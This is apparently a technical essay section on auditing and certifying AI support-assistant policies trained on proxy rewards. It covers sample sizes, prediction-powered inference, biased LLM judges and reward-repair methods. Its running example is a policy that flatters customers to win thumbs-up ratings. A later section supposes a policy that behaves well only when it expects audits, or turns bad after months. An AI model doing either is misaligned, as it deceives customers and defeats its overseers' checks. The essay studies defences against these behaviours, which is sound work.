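$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\big[p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}}) + p_{\text{base}}(1-p_{\text{base}})\big]}{(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{base}})^2}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the rates of solved problems. The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a policy that is no better than the baseline. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing a policy that really has the gain in question.

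The policy that SPIBB returned from 1,000 logged conversations, with 98% thorough replies and 2% flattering ones, solves 69.0% of problems, and the baseline solves 57.4%. The company therefore needs about 210 audits of each policy to certify the improvement. In a typical pair of samples this size, the observed gain is 0.116 with a standard error of 0.047, which certifies a true gain of at least 0.039 at 95% confidence.

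| What the company wants to show | Difference in rate of solved problems | Audits per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always flattering is worse than the baseline | −0.374 | about 18 |
| The 98% thorough mix is better than the baseline | +0.116 | about 210 |
| A policy with half that gain is better than the baseline | +0.058 | about 880 |
| An equally good policy is at most 0.01 worse than the baseline | 0 | about 30,000 |

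Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of audits needed. The worst policy in the example therefore takes the fewest audits to expose, and certifying the small tolerance of 0.01 from the first section takes a very large number.

Rare disasters need a different calculation, because they hardly change the average. Suppose a few replies in every hundred thousand tell a customer to do something that wipes their data. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no such reply in $n$ audits is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. After $n$ audits without a disaster, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 audits without a disaster.

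One disaster in the sample raises the limit to about $4.7/n$ and the number of audits required to about 47,000. Even a policy with a true disaster rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the allowed rate, would produce at least one disaster in 63% of samples of 30,000, so a policy has to be much safer than required to pass reliably.

### Using the proxy without trusting it

Thumbs-up ratings cost nothing and phone calls cost a lot, so it would help if the ratings could replace some of the calls. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to do this that stays valid however bad the cheap measurement is. Let $f$ be a cheap prediction available for all $N$ conversations, and $Y$ the true outcome, known only for $n$ audited ones. The estimate of the true rate is

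$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_i - Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction. The second, which they call the rectifier, is the average amount by which the prediction over-rated the audited conversations. If the prediction is the proxy reward, the rectifier estimates the average proxy error under the new policy. That is the quantity in the gain identity on which a proxy certificate puts no limit. The 95% interval is

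$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the prediction's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ that of the predictions. With a large $N$ the second fraction nearly vanishes, and the width depends on how much the errors vary. A constant error would do no harm at all.

Suppose the company has a language model read 10,000 conversations from the 98% thorough mix and guess whether each reply solved the problem. It guesses yes in 78% of them. Staff phone 200 of these customers, chosen at random, and find that 138 had their problem solved, while the model had guessed yes for 156. The model wrongly guessed yes for 20 customers and no for 2, so the rectifier is (20 − 2)/200 = 0.09.

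| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the model's guesses as the truth | 0.78 | 0.772 to 0.788 |
| Use the 200 calls alone | 0.69 | 0.626 to 0.754 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.69 | 0.645 to 0.735 |

Treating the guesses as the truth gives the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the real rate of 0.69 by a wide margin. Without the guesses, it would take about 400 calls to get an interval as narrow as the prediction-powered one.

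Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets where they already had the true labels. The interval that treated predictions as true labels missed the right answer in every application. Their method needed 189 human labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, while using labels alone required 449. Across six problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by about 15% to 60%. It assumes that the audited cases come from the same distribution as the rest and that the predictor was built without them. It makes no assumption about the predictor's accuracy.

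A poor predictor can still waste effort. In the earlier table of 1,000 baseline conversations, the click and the outcome disagree in 280, because 147 customers clicked without having their problem solved and 133 did the reverse. The variance of the errors is then 0.28, which is more than the 0.245 of the outcome itself, so correcting the clicks would take about 14% more audits than ignoring them. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions a weight $\lambda$:

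$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{audited}}\big)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average audited outcome, and the bracket compares the average prediction over all conversations with the average over the audited ones. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula uses only the audits, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the original estimator. The best weight for the clicks is about 0.43, which reduces the number of audits needed by about 18%. Thumbs-up is a weak substitute for phone calls in this example, and a model that reads the conversation could be much better.

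### Why each policy needs its own audits

Auditing only the baseline can miss most of a new policy's proxy error. If the company used the baseline's average error of 0.014 as the correction, the always-flattering policy would score 0.886, but audits of that policy's own conversations would find an error of 0.7.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same mistake with real models. It compares the accuracy of two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from an exam benchmark, using a third model, Mistral Large, to mark the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points better, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the marks with error rates estimated once and applied to both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points, a statistically significant result in the wrong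 direction.

PPI++ with audits of each model's own answers put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. The direction was right, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points still excluded the true lead of 4.8. The marker was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures a marker's accuracy with an index $J$, the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. $J$ is 1 for a perfect marker and 0 for one that guesses, and here it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. On mathematics questions, where $J$ was higher for both models, PPI++ put the gap at −0.9 points, and its interval included the true value of +0.3. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and weakening the claim when it is low.

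The company could also choose which conversations to audit. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for deciding which items should get an expensive rating. Whether the rules help depends on the cheap rating's overall error, the variance of the expensive rating, and how much the cheap rating's errors vary across items. In the support example, thumbs-up errors vary widely because the large ones occur on flattering replies. Auditing those replies more often would help, provided the company corrects for over-sampling them.

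Ordinary confidence intervals may be invalid if the choice of what to measure next depends on earlier results. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that ignores the preferences already observed. The paper extends the approach to rankings of language models in which earlier answers influence which pair people compare next.

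### Repairing the proxy from comparisons

Audits can reject a bad policy, but they don't produce a better one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use human judgements to correct the proxy itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), needs a proxy that someone has written down and a baseline policy. It then repeats four steps:

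1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and the baseline, and record histories from both.
3. Ask people which history they prefer in each pair, with one history from each policy.
4. Learn a correction $g$ from all the comparisons so far, add it to the original proxy, and return to step 1.

The correction minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\tilde R + g) \;+\; \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy agreed}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy disagreed}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

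where $\tau$ is a history and $g(\tau)$ the total correction along it. The first term pushes the corrected reward to rank histories as people do. The second discourages changes where the original proxy already ranked the pair correctly. When the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, one could either raise the score of the better history or lower the score of the worse one. The third term makes lowering cheaper, because most known cases of reward hacking come from a proxy that over-rates something. Both penalties fade as the proxy accumulates comparisons that it ranks correctly.

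In the support example, the first trained policy always flatters. Reviewers who judge replies by whether they solve the problem would mostly prefer the baseline's replies, and the correction would lower the flattering reply's score from 0.9 to below 0.5. Thorough replies would then score highest, at 0.7, and the next policy would send only those.

The method can also stop too early. Suppose a short video would solve 80% of problems, but the proxy rates it at 0.6 and the baseline never sends it. Once the flattering reply's score has dropped, the trained policy sends thorough replies and reviewers agree with the proxy's ranking, so nobody ever tries the video. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this kind. They also describe a version that explores more widely and prove a bound on its total regret, but it is impractical in large environments and their main experiments leave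 it out.

They tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with known flaws in the proxy.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Average speed is highest when automated cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Treatment cost comes before the patient's health | 1,521 |
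| Pandemic lockdowns | The political cost of lockdowns is missing | 6,241 |

Each round compares every recorded history of one policy with every recorded history of the other, so the 361 comparisons come from only 19 histories of each.

PBRR beat the baseline policy in all four tasks. After two rounds it was well ahead of the alternatives, such as learning a reward entirely from comparisons, in every task except traffic, where it tied with one of them. Over nine runs per task, it was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on the other three tasks, and no alternative significantly beat it once people's comparisons began to arrive. In the tomato task, the method that learned from scratch still wrongly rewarded standing on a tomato square after 1,800 comparisons, so the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

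These experiments simulated human preferences with a formula that drew each preference at random, favouring the history with the higher true return. The results therefore show how efficiently PBRR uses judgements that reflect the true reward, but not whether people would supply such judgements. In the tomato task, doubling the noise in the preferences hurt performance, and starting from a random reward instead of a flawed but informative one prevented near-optimal performance. In the insulin task, training a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

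### A guarantee of not falling below the baseline

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a guarantee in the true reward. If the trained policy comes out the same in two successive rounds, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}, R) \ge J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

The repaired reward and the true reward are therefore unhackable, in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, for the set containing only these two policies. This result depends on several strong assumptions.

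- People compare every pair of histories that the two policies can produce, and each policy can produce only finitely many.
- They never make a mistake, and always prefer the history with less regret. Regret here adds up, over the steps, how much worse each action was than the best one available.
- The repaired reward agrees with every comparison, and training finds the best policy for it.
- The two penalties in the loss fade to zero, and each round compares the trained policy with the baseline.

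The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so none of its histories has any regret under that reward. The repaired reward ranks every pair as people do, so none of the trained policy's histories has more true regret than any of the baseline's. Its average true regret is therefore no higher than the baseline's.

This means the new policy's worst history has to match the baseline's best one. The support baseline sends its best reply, the thorough one, 40% of the time, so the loop can't settle until the assistant always sends that reply. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop will settle. It also has no $\delta$, because it assumes there is no sampling error, which a certificate has to cover. A company could use PBRR to find a policy and then certify it with a fresh audit, which for a gain of 0.116 would take the 210 conversations per policy calculated above.

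### Outcomes that come late or never

Many true outcomes, such as survival in the heart drug trial or the effect of a crop treatment, appear too late to guide a release. The company can limit the new policy's share of traffic while it waits, or audit something that appears sooner, such as whether the customer writes again within a week. The quicker measure is another proxy, so a certificate on it has all the problems described in the previous sections.

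When some outcomes are missing, the company can still calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose 10% of audited customers under each policy don't answer the phone, and the others show the usual rates of 0.690 and 0.574. In the worst case, every missing customer of the new policy had an unsolved problem and every missing customer of the baseline had a solved one. The rates are then 0.621 and 0.617, which removes nearly all of the gain. With more than about 10.4% missing, the worst case is a loss. More calls at the same response rate would not help, so beyond that point the money is better spent on reaching the people already in the sample who haven't answered.

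### Judges who are themselves a proxy

If staff read the conversations instead of phoning customers, the audit measures their opinion of the reply. Suppose they recognise 90% of solved problems, but also count unsolved problems as solved 10% of the time after an ordinary or thorough reply and 70% of the time after a flattering one, because it sounds confident. They would then score the baseline at 0.569 and the always-flattering policy at 0.74. A large audit would certify a gain of 0.171 for a policy that actually loses 0.374.

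Reviewers can also apply a different standard from the one the method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices between short clips of behaviour matched regret more closely than total reward. They say it is unclear whether people would use regret to judge whole histories, as their theorem requires, and note newer work arguing for a different definition of regret.

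The best solution is to check the reviewers' scores against outcomes for a subsample of each policy's conversations, and to correct them as one would correct a language model's scores. This works for the support company because a problem is either solved or not. When the objective is a matter of judgement, such as whether advice was considerate, there is no outcome to check against. A certificate based on the reviewers' scores then covers their judgement and inherits its blind spots, as the learned cost models in HC-RLHF do.

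### Policies that behave differently when audited

A capable policy might do well only in the conversations it expects someone to check. The company can get some protection by sampling at random from ordinary traffic after the conversations have ended, because the policy can't know during a conversation whether staff will pick it. This protection depends on evidence that the policy can't alter, such as a customer's answer on the phone, and is weaker where the policy writes the records itself.

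It also can't cover a policy that behaves well for months and then changes, because every audit samples the past. Continued auditing shortens the time until someone notices. Suppose seven problems are audited each week, and an alarm goes off when two or fewer of them were solved. If the certified mix switched to flattery, the alarm would catch it within a week 85% of the time, with a false alarm about one week in thirty. With so few audits, disasters that occur once in 10,000 conversations would still go unnoticed for years.

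### Collecting labels without running the new policy

Auditing a new policy means first running it on real customers. This can do little damage when the possible harm is ordinary. If the company tries the always-flattering policy on 18 customers, about seven more of them will have an unsolved problem than under the baseline. But testing a policy that causes a disaster in 1 of every 10,000 trials would cause about three disasters over 30,000 trials. Starting from a safe policy and releasing the new one gradually, as in conformal policy control, limits the exposure but also delays the evidence.

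The company can instead audit the baseline's log and reweight the answers, as high-confidence policy improvement does with thumbs-up ratings. Weighting each solved problem by the density ratio minus 1 gives a direct estimate of the true gain. For the 98% thorough mix, this takes about 400 audits, slightly fewer than the 420 needed to run and audit both policies, and no customer receives an untested reply. For the always-flattering policy, it takes about 440 audits, compared with 36 for running and auditing both policies, because only about nine of the 440 logged conversations would contain a flattering reply. Reweighting can't estimate the effect of replies that the baseline never sends.

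Another option is to let the new policy act only where the evidence is clear. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) study this in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, for decisions about whether to treat someone. Their algorithm uses half the data to find the policy with the best estimated results, along with all the others that look nearly as good. It makes a cautious version of each of these others, which abstains wherever it disagrees with the best policy, then uses the other half of the data to pick the best cautious version. Where that version abstains, a trusted default or an expert decides. They connect this to safe policy improvement, with the baseline as the default.

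Their guarantees assume that the log has no hidden confounders and that everyone had at least a minimum chance of each treatment. The policy also abstains only because of uncertainty about the logged outcome. If that outcome is a thumbs-up, a policy learned from a large log would not abstain from flattery.
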